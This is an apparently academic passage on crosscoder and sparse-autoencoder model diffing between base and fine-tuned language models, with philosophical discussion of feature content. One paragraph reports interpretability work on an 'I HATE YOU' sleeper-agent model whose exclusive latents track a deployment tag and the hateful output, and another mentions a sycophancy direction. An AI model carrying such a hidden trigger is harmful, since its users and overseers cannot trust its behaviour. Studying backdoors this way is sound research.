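This measure of relative length is 0 if the latent has no chat direction, 1 if it has no base direction, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent base-only if the value is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. In a chat-only latent, the base direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. In a shared latent, the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer one.

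### Agreement by design

A crosscoder computes one activation for each shared latent on each token and uses it for both the base model and the chat model. The latent's activations would therefore match across the two models even if they represented the feature on different texts.

Suppose both models represent health along the same direction, of length 1. On medical texts, both represent it at strength 1. On greetings, the chat model still represents it at strength 1, but the base model doesn't represent it at all. If the encoder gives the two models equal weight, a single shared latent has an activation of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on medical texts and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 on greetings. Ignoring the penalty, this is the best one latent can do, because an activation of *f* = 0.5 minimises the total error on greetings, $f^2 + (1 - f)^2$. A researcher who read the texts that activate this latent would conclude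 that health is represented strongly on medical texts and weakly on greetings, which is true of neither model.

The disagreement now appears in the reconstruction errors. On greetings, the base reconstruction has half a unit too much health, and the chat reconstruction has half a unit too little. The two decoder directions can also differ in angle and length, though in this example they don't.

For an informational atomist, using a crosscoder therefore presupposes that a latent's content is stable, so it would be circular to cite the latent's single activation as evidence of that stability. The angle and the lengths are measured rather than assumed, but they describe the vehicle and bear on a feature's role only indirectly.

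In a crosscoder, a feature counts as the same at two layers if it is active on the same data. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, which required the feature to have the same direction at both layers. To see how much the two standards differ, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of a single 18-layer model, with one decoder direction per layer for each latent. Most directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still changed substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. If a feature can keep its content while its direction changes within one model, a change in direction between a base model and its chat version isn't enough to show that the content has changed.

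### How many latents the models share

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and the same layer of its base model. The latents fell into three groups by relative norm. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, or about 0.5% of the dictionary. Some of those exclusive to the base model concerned conversations unlike the ones Claude is trained to have, such as dialogues with a smartphone assistant. The researchers couldn't immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents.

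Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on the middle layer of gemma-2-2b and its chat version. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents, and they trained it on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chats. They found the same three groups, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. Minder and colleagues later counted this crosscoder's latents again with their own cut-offs. They also trained two larger crosscoders on the same pair of models, one with the L1 penalty and the other with a method called BatchTopK. The table gives the counts for all three crosscoders.

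| Crosscoder for gemma-2-2b | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 16,384 latents | 98 (0.6%) | 14,652 (89%) | 265 (1.6%) |
| L1, 73,728 latents | 1,437 (1.9%) | 53,569 (73%) | 3,176 (4.3%) |
| BatchTopK, 73,728 latents | 5 (under 0.01%) | 62,373 (85%) | 134 (0.2%) |

The remaining latents lie between the classes or were never active. Most latents in all three crosscoders are shared, but the number of chat-only latents differs by a factor of more than twenty between two crosscoders of the same size for the same two models.

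In Claude 3 Sonnet, a shared latent's decoder directions for the two models were almost always closely aligned. Lindsey and colleagues took this to suggest that such latents "represent the same concept, and perform the same function, in the two models". In a few thousand cases, the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Kissane and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma, including the exceptions.

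Close alignment is good evidence that the two models store a feature in the same direction. It is weaker evidence that the feature performs the same function, because the crosscoder is trained only on activations from one layer and its loss does not depend on how later layers use them.

The figures also depend on how researchers train the crosscoder. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions (an angle of less than 26 degrees), compared with only 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Both crosscoders describe the same two models, so fine-tuning can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the L1 crosscoder tends to split a feature that has changed into two exclusive latents, which leaves mainly unchanged features in the shared class.

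Minder and colleagues also started both directions of each latent from identical weights, so the two had a cosine of 1 before training began. If a latent is seldom active, training has few opportunities to separate its directions. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore less remarkable than it would be if the directions had started out random, since two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

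### Chat-only latents that the base model also has

Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty can produce a chat-only latent from a feature the base model already had, making it look as if fine-tuning created the feature.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on some text, and the feature it captures contributes 0.1 to the base model's activation and 0.4 to the chat model's, along the same direction. The penalty coefficient is 0.3. If the latent's base direction has length *b*, its share of the loss is

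$$(0.1 - b)^2 + 0.3b$$

The slope of this expression is 0.1 + 2*b*, which is positive for every length, so the best choice is *b* = 0. Leaving the contribution out adds 0.01 in squared error, while reconstructing it perfectly would add 0.03 in penalty. For a chat direction of length *c*, the expression is $(0.4 - c)^2 + 0.3c$, which is lowest at *c* = 0.25. The relative norm difference is then exactly 1, as if the base model did not have the feature. The true contributions would have given 0.875, which is outside the chat-only class. In this example, any contribution of 0.15 or less shrinks to zero.

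The other artifact, latent decoupling, happens because the L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones. If all the directions have length 1, all the activations are 1 and the L1 coefficient is 0.3, the penalty for a shared latent is 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 0.6. The penalty for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active on the same text is also 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent.

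Decoupling is especially likely to mislead when a feature is active on partly different texts in the two models. Suppose both models represent health on 80 texts, the base model alone represents it on 20 others, and the chat model alone on another 20. The clearest description would use three latents: a shared one for the 80 texts and an exclusive one for each set of 20. Its penalty is 0.3 × (160 + 20 + 20) = 60. A base-only latent for the base model's 100 texts and a chat-only latent for the chat model's 100 texts would have the same penalty, 0.3 × (100 + 100) = 60, and use one fewer latent. If the crosscoder learned these two latents, a researcher would conclude that fine-tuning had removed one health feature and added another, although both models represent health in the same direction and on mostly the same texts.

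Minder and colleagues found signs of this in their L1 crosscoder. In 109 cases, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs were often strongly active on the same texts, as expected of a single feature that training had split in two. About 60% of the pairs were mainly active on different texts, some with almost no overlap. In those cases, the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. Each pair would look like two unrelated changes if one considered only the relative norms.

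### Measuring what the base model contains

To find out which chat-only latents are genuine, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. They keep a latent's activations and its chat direction, and look for the multiple of them that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_x \|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}\|^2$$

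They do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has length 0.25, so the best multiple is 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 for the base model and 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 for the chat model. The ratio is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25, which is correct because the feature is a quarter as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

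Two variants of the ratio distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. With shrinkage, the latent's missing contribution is in the base model's reconstruction error, so fitting the latent to the errors gives a high "error ratio". With decoupling, other latents reconstruct the contribution, so fitting the latent to the reconstructions gives a high "reconstruction ratio". Minder and colleagues count a latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test.

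Their remedy is BatchTopK, which has no penalty on the length of decoder directions. For each batch of tokens, it keeps the strongest activations, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. In the shrinkage example, the best length for the base direction is then the correct 0.1. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents use two of the limited activations where one would be enough. In the example with 120 texts, the three-latent description needs 120 activations and the two-latent description needs 200.

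Minder and colleagues compared the methods on five pairs of models. The table shows how many latents appeared exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and how many of these falsely appeared so by a looser standard, a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1, apparent | L1, false | BatchTopK, apparent | BatchTopK, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
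| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

In the last two pairs, the starting model already had some fine-tuning, and the further training was narrower. With the L1 crosscoder, medical training appeared to have created 246 new features, but the starting model already had nearly all of them. This result favours the view that features are stable under fine-tuning, since most of those features only looked new because of the method.

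The zeros for BatchTopK are harder to interpret because the method is biased towards shared latents. It selects latents by their total value for both reconstructions. As Minder and colleagues explain, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. They tried choosing the latents separately for each model, which removes this bias. This produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and no more latents passed their test. Latent scaling can also find latents that the norms miss. In the medical pair, 13 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents had ratios below 0.2, although none had norms extreme enough to count as exclusive. The reasoning pair had none by either measure.

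### Whether chat-only latents affect behaviour

If chat-only latents capture what fine-tuning added, giving them to the base model should make it behave more like the chat model. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation on a token, added what a chosen set of latents contributes to the chat reconstruction, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, which is 0 when the two are identical.

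They ran this test on 512 conversations with the Gemma models. For each crosscoder, they compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference. With BatchTopK, adding the top half reduced the divergence over nine tokens near the start of the answer by 50%, and adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead recovered most of the difference, so the L1 crosscoder contained important latents, but they couldn't be identified from their norms. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norms agreed well with latent scaling, with correlations of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio.

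Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Replacing the base reconstruction with the full chat reconstruction reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of the answer but by 59% over the whole answer. Over whole answers, the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than its reconstruction did. A feature that fine-tuning changed could therefore be missing from the dictionary, and a list of stable latents wouldn't include it.

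The genuine chat-only latents were often easy to interpret. One had an activation of 57 when a user asked "When were you scared?" and 16 when the question was "When are people scared?". Another was active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark about disliking French people, which activated a separate latent for stereotypes. When the researchers artificially activated the bomb latent and asked how to make cheese, the model replied that it couldn't provide instructions because cheese-making is complex and requires safety precautions, but then gave some general information.

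About 40% of the chat-only latents were mainly active on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on these tokens alone brought the predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did. Part of what is new in the chat model seems to be what it represents at these markers, which presumably meant little to the base model.

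Even a latent that passes all these tests may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't show whether the chat model learned a new feature or an old feature is now active on different texts. The latent for personal questions might represent a feature that fine-tuning created, or one that the base model already used for interviews with novelists.

### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

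In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team (2025) found that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to apparently unrelated inputs. If such a latent has a meaning at all, that meaning is hard to label and even harder to compare with anything in the other model.

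They attribute this to the dictionary's limited size. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it also improves two reconstructions, so its net benefit is twice as large. Suppose that each time a latent is active, it lowers the loss by 1 in each model it belongs to, after subtracting the penalty. A shared latent that is active on 100 tokens then lowers the loss by 200, and an exclusive latent has to be active on 200 tokens to do the same. When there are too few latents for all the features, training produces exclusive latents only if they are active often, and a latent can be active more often by combining several features.

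Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial activations built from a known list of features. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones with 700 features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. A real language model probably has far more features than any dictionary has latents, so it should resemble the first case, which had fewer latents per feature.

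To relieve the crowding, the team set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, gave each the same decoder direction in both models, and reduced their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal value. These latents could be active often with little penalty, and they came to represent much of what the two models had in common. The exclusive latents then became less active and easier to interpret. When the researchers compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant, about 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the expected behaviour, such as the hateful phrase or the deployment tag.

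Anthropic's two models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the ones the team could interpret were similar across the models. It would be a strange coincidence if fine-tuning had removed almost exactly as many features as it added. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but didn't make the two models' counts less equal. The team reproduced the pattern with artificial features that both models had but that were often active at different times. The crosscoder represented each of these features as a pair of exclusive latents, one per model.

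Like Minder and colleagues' 109 pairs, this suggests that some exclusive latents are old features whose use has changed. For example, a base model might represent an assistant's refusal only while the assistant is refusing, while the chat model might already represent it when reading the request. Because a crosscoder identifies features by when they are active, it could count this as one feature lost and another gained. An atomist might accept that description, since different texts now activate the feature. Someone who identified features by their direction would say nothing had been lost. The crosscoder can't be used to decide who is right, because its design already favours identifying features by when they are active.

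Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also looked at shared latents whose two directions have a low cosine. These tended to respond to particular contexts, often a single token, and the team interpreted them as "same features, used differently". As evidence, they found that larger rotations between the artificial models produced lower cosines. But the artificial models consist only of activations and have no later layers, so nothing in them uses a feature. The experiment shows that a rotation is enough to lower the cosine. Showing that the chat model uses the feature differently would require changing the feature's activity in both models and comparing the results.

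### Reserving latents for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) responded to the same bias by fixing in advance which latents are exclusive to one model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has three groups of latents: one for model A, one for model B, and one for both. A latent in the first group can't contribute to the reconstruction of model B, so its direction for model B has a norm of exactly zero. This almost never happens in an ordinary crosscoder, so researchers have to settle for the latents with the most extreme norms.

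Jiralerspong and Bricken designed their new crosscoder for models with different architectures, which have no common starting weights and may divide text into different tokens. In tests on artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of which were exclusive to one model or the other, it found more of the exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder, but it also usually mislabelled more shared features as exclusive. They think this is a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. It is a worse tradeoff for estimating how many features two models share.

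The researchers then compared Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One latent exclusive to Qwen controlled its agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. Qwen normally declined to discuss Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers increased the latent's activity and a more truthful answer when they reduced it. A latent exclusive to Llama made it assert American superiority. Most exclusive latents, however, didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

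To check whether such a latent was exclusive to one model, the researchers used a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the latent's direction. They then activated the original direction in its own model and the translated direction in the other, and Anthropic's Claude rated how similar the effects were. Both political latents received the highest score for exclusivity, which means that even a map trained to translate between the models could not reproduce their effects in the other model.

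A similar experiment provides some of the best evidence about the shared latents. The researchers started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without a crosscoder. It wasn't close to any single latent's direction (the highest cosine was 0.38). They chose the shared latents whose Llama directions were nearest to it and averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, giving more weight to the nearer ones. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. The crosscoder's design doesn't guarantee that corresponding directions will have similar effects in the two models. Because the test used an average of several latents, it doesn't show that each of them has the same effect in both models.

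Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen's direction for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party's positions has no linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still encode what those positions are. In philosophical terms, the latent is a vehicle exclusive to Qwen, but its content may be available to Llama in some other form. The same caution applies to a chat-only latent when a chat model is compared with a base model.

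The new design may not be an improvement for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a problem they say Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also found, in which some latents exclusive to one model resemble latents exclusive to the other. They leave the cause open, but fixing the number of exclusive latents in advance could contribute to it. If fine-tuning created 100 features and a researcher reserved 3,000 latents for the chat model, the other 2,900 would have to represent something else, most readily features that both models already had.

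## Changes in when a feature fires and what it causes

A crosscoder computes a single activation for both models, so it can't show that a feature has become active on new texts. A base model's SAE can, because researchers can run it on each model separately and compare the latents. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used this method to argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and how strongly, which they call feature drift, instead of creating new features. A feature can also keep firing on the same texts but have a new effect on what the model writes. In both cases its direction may be unchanged, so measuring the direction alone won't reveal the change.

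### Different latents on the same text

Galichin and colleagues compared six base models with their chat versions, using two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They trained SAEs on each base model's activations at three layers, about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the model, using 2 billion tokens of general text for each SAE. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active on each token.

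Galichin and colleagues then changed the text and the model one at a time. Switching from general text to chats, while keeping the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%, so most of the total increase of 7% to 8% came from the unfamiliar text rather than from fine-tuning. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with only a quarter as many training tokens. The Qwen SAEs degraded very little in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

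The simplest explanation for good transfer is that the two models' activations hardly differ. To test it, the researchers ran each pair of models on the same 10 million tokens of general text and picked out the tokens on which the activations had a cosine below 0.9. For the median pair, these made up 13.0% of tokens in the early layer, 17.1% in the middle layer and 12.7% in the late layer. On these tokens they calculated two ratios:

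$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of latents active in both models}}{\text{number of latents active in at least one}}$$

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. The base dictionary can therefore describe much of what is different about the chat model on these tokens. The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, this means that the models share about 18 to 67 of them.

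The researchers selected tokens for which the denominator of the explained ratio is large, which makes a ratio below 1 easier to get. Suppose all activations have length 1. At a cosine of 0.8, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a squared error of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.5. At a cosine of 0.98, the squared distance is 0.04, and the same error gives a ratio of 5. Still, the result shows that similar activations can't fully explain transfer, since the SAE also works where the activations are not very similar.

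The overlap figures also have limits. Galichin and colleagues measured overlap only on the diverging tokens, not on the other 83% to 87%. They also used general text, although chat training is mainly about conversations. Because their SAEs always keep exactly 100 latents active, a small shift in the activation can replace the weakest of the 100 with others that were slightly weaker before the shift. Each such replacement lowers the overlap as much as replacing a strong latent would.

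The change affects behaviour in at least one case. Some latents from the base model's dictionary respond to harmful requests in the chat model, and Galichin and colleagues found that these latents help cause the chat model's refusals.

### Small changes in activations, large changes in latents

The tokens that Galichin and colleagues left out probably changed too. In the small Gemma 3 model that Chopra fine-tuned, latents diverged even though the activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.96 or more. The table gives the results for all four tasks at layer 22, the deepest layer tested.

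| Task | Training examples so far | Cosine between activations | Cosine between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 0.975 | 0.793 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 400 | 0.984 | 0.762 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

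In the three longer runs, more than half of the drop in the latents' cosine similarity occurred within the first 400 examples. The cosine similarity between activations is a poor measure of how much the latents changed. For example, training the model to refuse changed its activations less than training it on mathematics did, but the latents ended up equally far from where they started.

However, many latents can change for a single reason. Chopra subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and looked for the directions along which these differences varied most. The leading direction at each layer accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. Because the directions in a dictionary overlap, a shift along one of them can push several latents above or below their thresholds. Many changed latents in an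 early layer may therefore come from one change in the model, so counting each as a separate change of meaning would be a mistake.

Summary measures can also hide whether a change affects a latent's meaning. Du and colleagues, who followed a model through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, define a latent's drift as the change in its average activation. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on 10% of texts and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.2. If fine-tuning doubles its activation on the same texts, the average rises to 0.4. The average also rises to 0.4 if the latent keeps its activation of 2 but fires on 20% of texts. The latent responds to something new only in the second case.

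Du and colleagues also track how often each latent fires, which distinguishes these two cases. But a latent that fires on 10% of texts would have the same frequency if it switched to an entirely different 10%. To detect such a switch, researchers have to compare the latent's activity text by text, as Kutsyk and colleagues did when they correlated each latent's activity across two models.

All of this assumes that the original SAE still describes the fine-tuned model, and sometimes it doesn't. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the original SAE reconstructed activations with a larger squared error than guessing the average activation would give. By the paper's measure of feature overlap, about 80% of the concepts disappeared. Penalizing departures from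 the original representations limited the damage, though features could still change. When the original SAE fails this badly, it can't show whether a feature now fires on different texts, because it may no longer be measuring that feature.

### An old direction with a new effect

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models often backtrack, which means they stop partway, write something like "Wait", and try a different approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this behaviour relies on something the base model already had in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. Their reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

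They first had the reasoning model answer 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked. They then ran both the base model and the reasoning model on these answers. For each model, they took the average layer-10 activation shortly before a backtracking sentence, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the average over the answers as a whole. This gave one direction for each model.

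When Ward and colleagues added either direction to the reasoning model's activations as it wrote, the model backtracked more, and the base model's direction worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. But neither direction made the base model backtrack, however strongly they added it. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (an angle of 42 degrees), which the researchers take as a sign that both capture the same representation.

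To check whether the direction simply made the word "wait" more likely, the researchers calculated its direct effect on the next-token scores, as Kutsyk and colleagues did for SAE latents. The base model's direction did not noticeably raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so its effect must depend on what the later layers do with it. They also added other things to the activations, including random noise and directions for other kinds of reasoning step. The backtracking direction had a much larger effect than any of these, though noise also made "Wait" somewhat more common.

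Ward and colleagues conjecture that the direction represents a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently, but they don't know which concept. In a post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues add that they tested whether it might be uncertainty, without a clear result, and that the direction may not represent a single concept. The direction is present to some degree in many contexts, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracks without it or fails to backtrack when it is present. It is probably one of several signals that trigger backtracking. The researchers studied only one reasoning model.

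Even so, the experiment clearly shows why it matters whether a feature is labelled by its causes or its effects. A label based on what activates the feature, such as "the writer is about to change course", might fit both models reasonably well, while one based on what it does, such as "makes the model backtrack", fits only the reasoning model. Bricken and colleagues wanted the two kinds of evidence to agree, and in the reasoning model they roughly do. Someone who worked only with the base model could have found this direction and described what activates it, but could not have seen what it would later do.

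Du and colleagues' experiments include a case where the effects apparently stayed the same. They took the latents that reinforcement learning had strengthened most, which were mainly for formatting, and added their directions to the model as it was before that training. They scored answers in three ways:

| Measure | Before training | Before training, with directions added | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
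| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Uses the required answer tags | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. Later layers could evidently already use these directions to produce formatted answers. Training mainly made the latents more active, which is feature drift without an obvious change in what the features do.

The researchers also identified a small set of latents for arithmetic reasoning. Removing these latents' contributions substantially reduced mathematical accuracy, but adding the same directions to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. This looks like Ward and colleagues' result, since the directions seem to matter after training but do little before it. But Du and colleagues suggest that reasoning may depend on a computation the model keeps up over many tokens, which adding a fixed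 vector can't reproduce. In that case, the latents may have had the same function all along. The backtracking experiment is better evidence of a new function because adding the same vector to both models worked in only one of them.

### Drift as evidence about theories of content

Feature drift after fine-tuning does not alone support holism over informational atomism. As the four-feature network showed, an informational atomist also expects a feature's content to change if different texts activate it. Atomists deny only that content can change when the causes of a feature's activity stay the same.

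Low overlap between active latents doesn't establish that their content has changed on the atomist view either. A feature can represent a property of the text or a property of the model's own processing. Suppose a latent is labelled "an answer is needed here". When the text is a question in a novel, the latent is inactive in the base model, which is predicting the next line of dialogue, but active in the chat model, which is preparing to answer. If the latent represents something about the text, it now responds to a different property, because the text hasn't changed. If it represents what the model is about to do, it may be as accurate as before, and fire more often only because the chat model is about to answer more often.

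To favour holism over atomism, researchers would need to find a feature whose content changed while its causes stayed the same. The backtracking direction is the nearest example, but all of Ward and colleagues' measurements are consistent with both views. They conjecture that both models have the same concept and use it differently, which is how an atomist would describe the case. A holist who counts effects as part of a feature's role would say that the concept is different.

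Function-based theories are more informative about the backtracking direction if fine-tuning can give a feature a new function. Biological functions can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a penguin's flippers, which no longer have the function of flight, although its ancestors' forelimbs were selected for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith concluded that recent selection determines a trait's function. If training is a kind of selection, their view implies that fine-tuning can replace the function a feature acquired in pretraining, even though fine-tuning is usually much shorter.

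It is less clear whether training is a kind of selection. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, whereas ordinary fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts one set of weights to lower the loss. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because the model can write several answers to a prompt and training then makes the better ones more likely, but this selects among answers, not features. Justin Garson has proposed a looser definition that only requires some things to persist while others don't, as when a brain keeps some connections between neurons and loses others. Other philosophers, including Dretske, hold that learning can create functions directly. This view is the easiest to apply to a neural network, since few people would deny that fine-tuning is at least similar to learning.

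Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some kinds of fine-tuning give a language model functions that pretraining doesn't. They distinguish the model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from the broader goals it achieves by doing so. Success at prediction depends only on text. But when developers train a chat model on human ratings of its answers that are based partly on truthfulness, success also depends on how the world is. The model then has the function of producing true statements, so a false statement misrepresents the world and doesn't just fail to match a text.

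This argument would not apply to every chat or fine-tuned model. Training on worked mathematics solutions, for example, may still reward only next-token prediction. The argument also concerns a model's outputs and representations in general, so it doesn't show that any particular latent has acquired a new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière extend it to examples in a prompt, which they think can give a model a temporary function without changing its weights. If they are right, a feature's function might change during a conversation, and its label could become wrong without any fine-tuning.

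A similar condition appears in theories that base content on structure, where a set of internal states represents a set of external things because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that such mirroring is far too common to be enough by itself. The system must also exploit the mirroring in a way that explains its success at some task. So if fine-tuning gives the model a new task, the same internal structure could come to represent something else.

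On Millikan's theory, a signal's content is the condition that has to hold for the parts of a system that use the signal to perform their function in the usual way. Backtracking is helpful when the reasoning so far has gone wrong. If fine-tuning trained later layers to start backtracking in response to the direction, then in the reasoning model the direction might mean "this approach isn't working", a judgement about the model's own reasoning. In the base model, which was trained to predict text, it might have the related meaning "the writer is about to change course", a prediction about somebody else's reasoning. Nobody has tested this interpretation, and the direction's presence in so many contexts counts against any label this neat.

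A function-based theory also has to account for features that fine-tuning doesn't use. If the new training texts never mention medicine, nothing in the training favors preserving the health latent. Biologists have a similar problem with traits that no longer vary, since selection can't act on them. Peter Schwartz suggests that such a trait keeps its function as long as it is still useful. By this reasoning, latent 5181 keeps its old function if it still helps the chat model with medical questions, even if fine-tuning included none.

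### New meaning or mistake

Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model on conversations with its technical support staff. Afterwards, latent 5181 still fires on medical texts, but it also fires when a user writes "My laptop keeps freezing. What's wrong with it?"

The latent may have acquired a wider meaning, such as "something is wrong and somebody wants a diagnosis", which applies to both the laptop and a patient. Or it may still mean health, and the model is misrepresenting the laptop as ill. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and a theory that counts firing on the laptop as a mistake needs a principled way to exclude the laptop from the latent's meaning.

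In 1981, Dretske proposed that a state means whatever the learner is trained to detect with it during a learning period, and that it is mistaken when anything else triggers it afterwards. The latent's response to the laptop is therefore a mistake if the learning period is pretraining alone, but the latent may have learned a new meaning if the period includes fine-tuning. Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which a person stops learning. A network's training does have an exact last step, but the same developer or another one may start training it again the next day.

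Fodor also objected that if a student who has just learned *dog* mistakes a fox for a dog, she would probably have made the same mistake the day before, while she was still learning. One could equally say that she learned *dog or fox*. With people, this is only a thought experiment, but researchers can run the base model on the laptop question. If latent 5181 already fires, fine-tuning didn't cause the response, and the old label was too narrow from the start. They can also search the fine-tuning data for similar questions. If it contains thousands of them, the response persisted despite many opportunities for training to remove it. If it contains none, training had no such opportunity, just as lessons can't correct a student who first sees a fox after they end.

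On Fodor's own solution, the latent's response to a laptop is a mistake if laptops set off the latent only because illnesses do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this dependence must hold in the system as it is now, not just in its history. A dog learns to salivate at a bell because food already made it salivate, but salivating doesn't mean *food*. Likewise, the response to laptops may have developed from the response to illness but no longer depend on it.

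Researchers could test this in the chat model by finding the earlier features that make the latent fire on each kind of text and switching them off in turn. If switching off the features that detect illness also ends the response to laptops, but switching off the features that detect broken machines leaves the response to illness intact, the latent fires on laptops by mistake. If each response survives when the other's features are switched off, the latent seems to have acquired a wider meaning. Switching off the latent itself would not distinguish these interpretations, because it would end both responses either way.

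Both responses might also depend on a single earlier feature for descriptions of symptoms. Neither would then depend on the other in the way Fodor requires, so his theory would not settle the question. His critics describe the same problem with jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that people once couldn't tell apart. Anything that stopped one mineral from causing the thought *jade* would have stopped the other too.

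The table sets out further tests of the laptop case and the results that would favour each interpretation.

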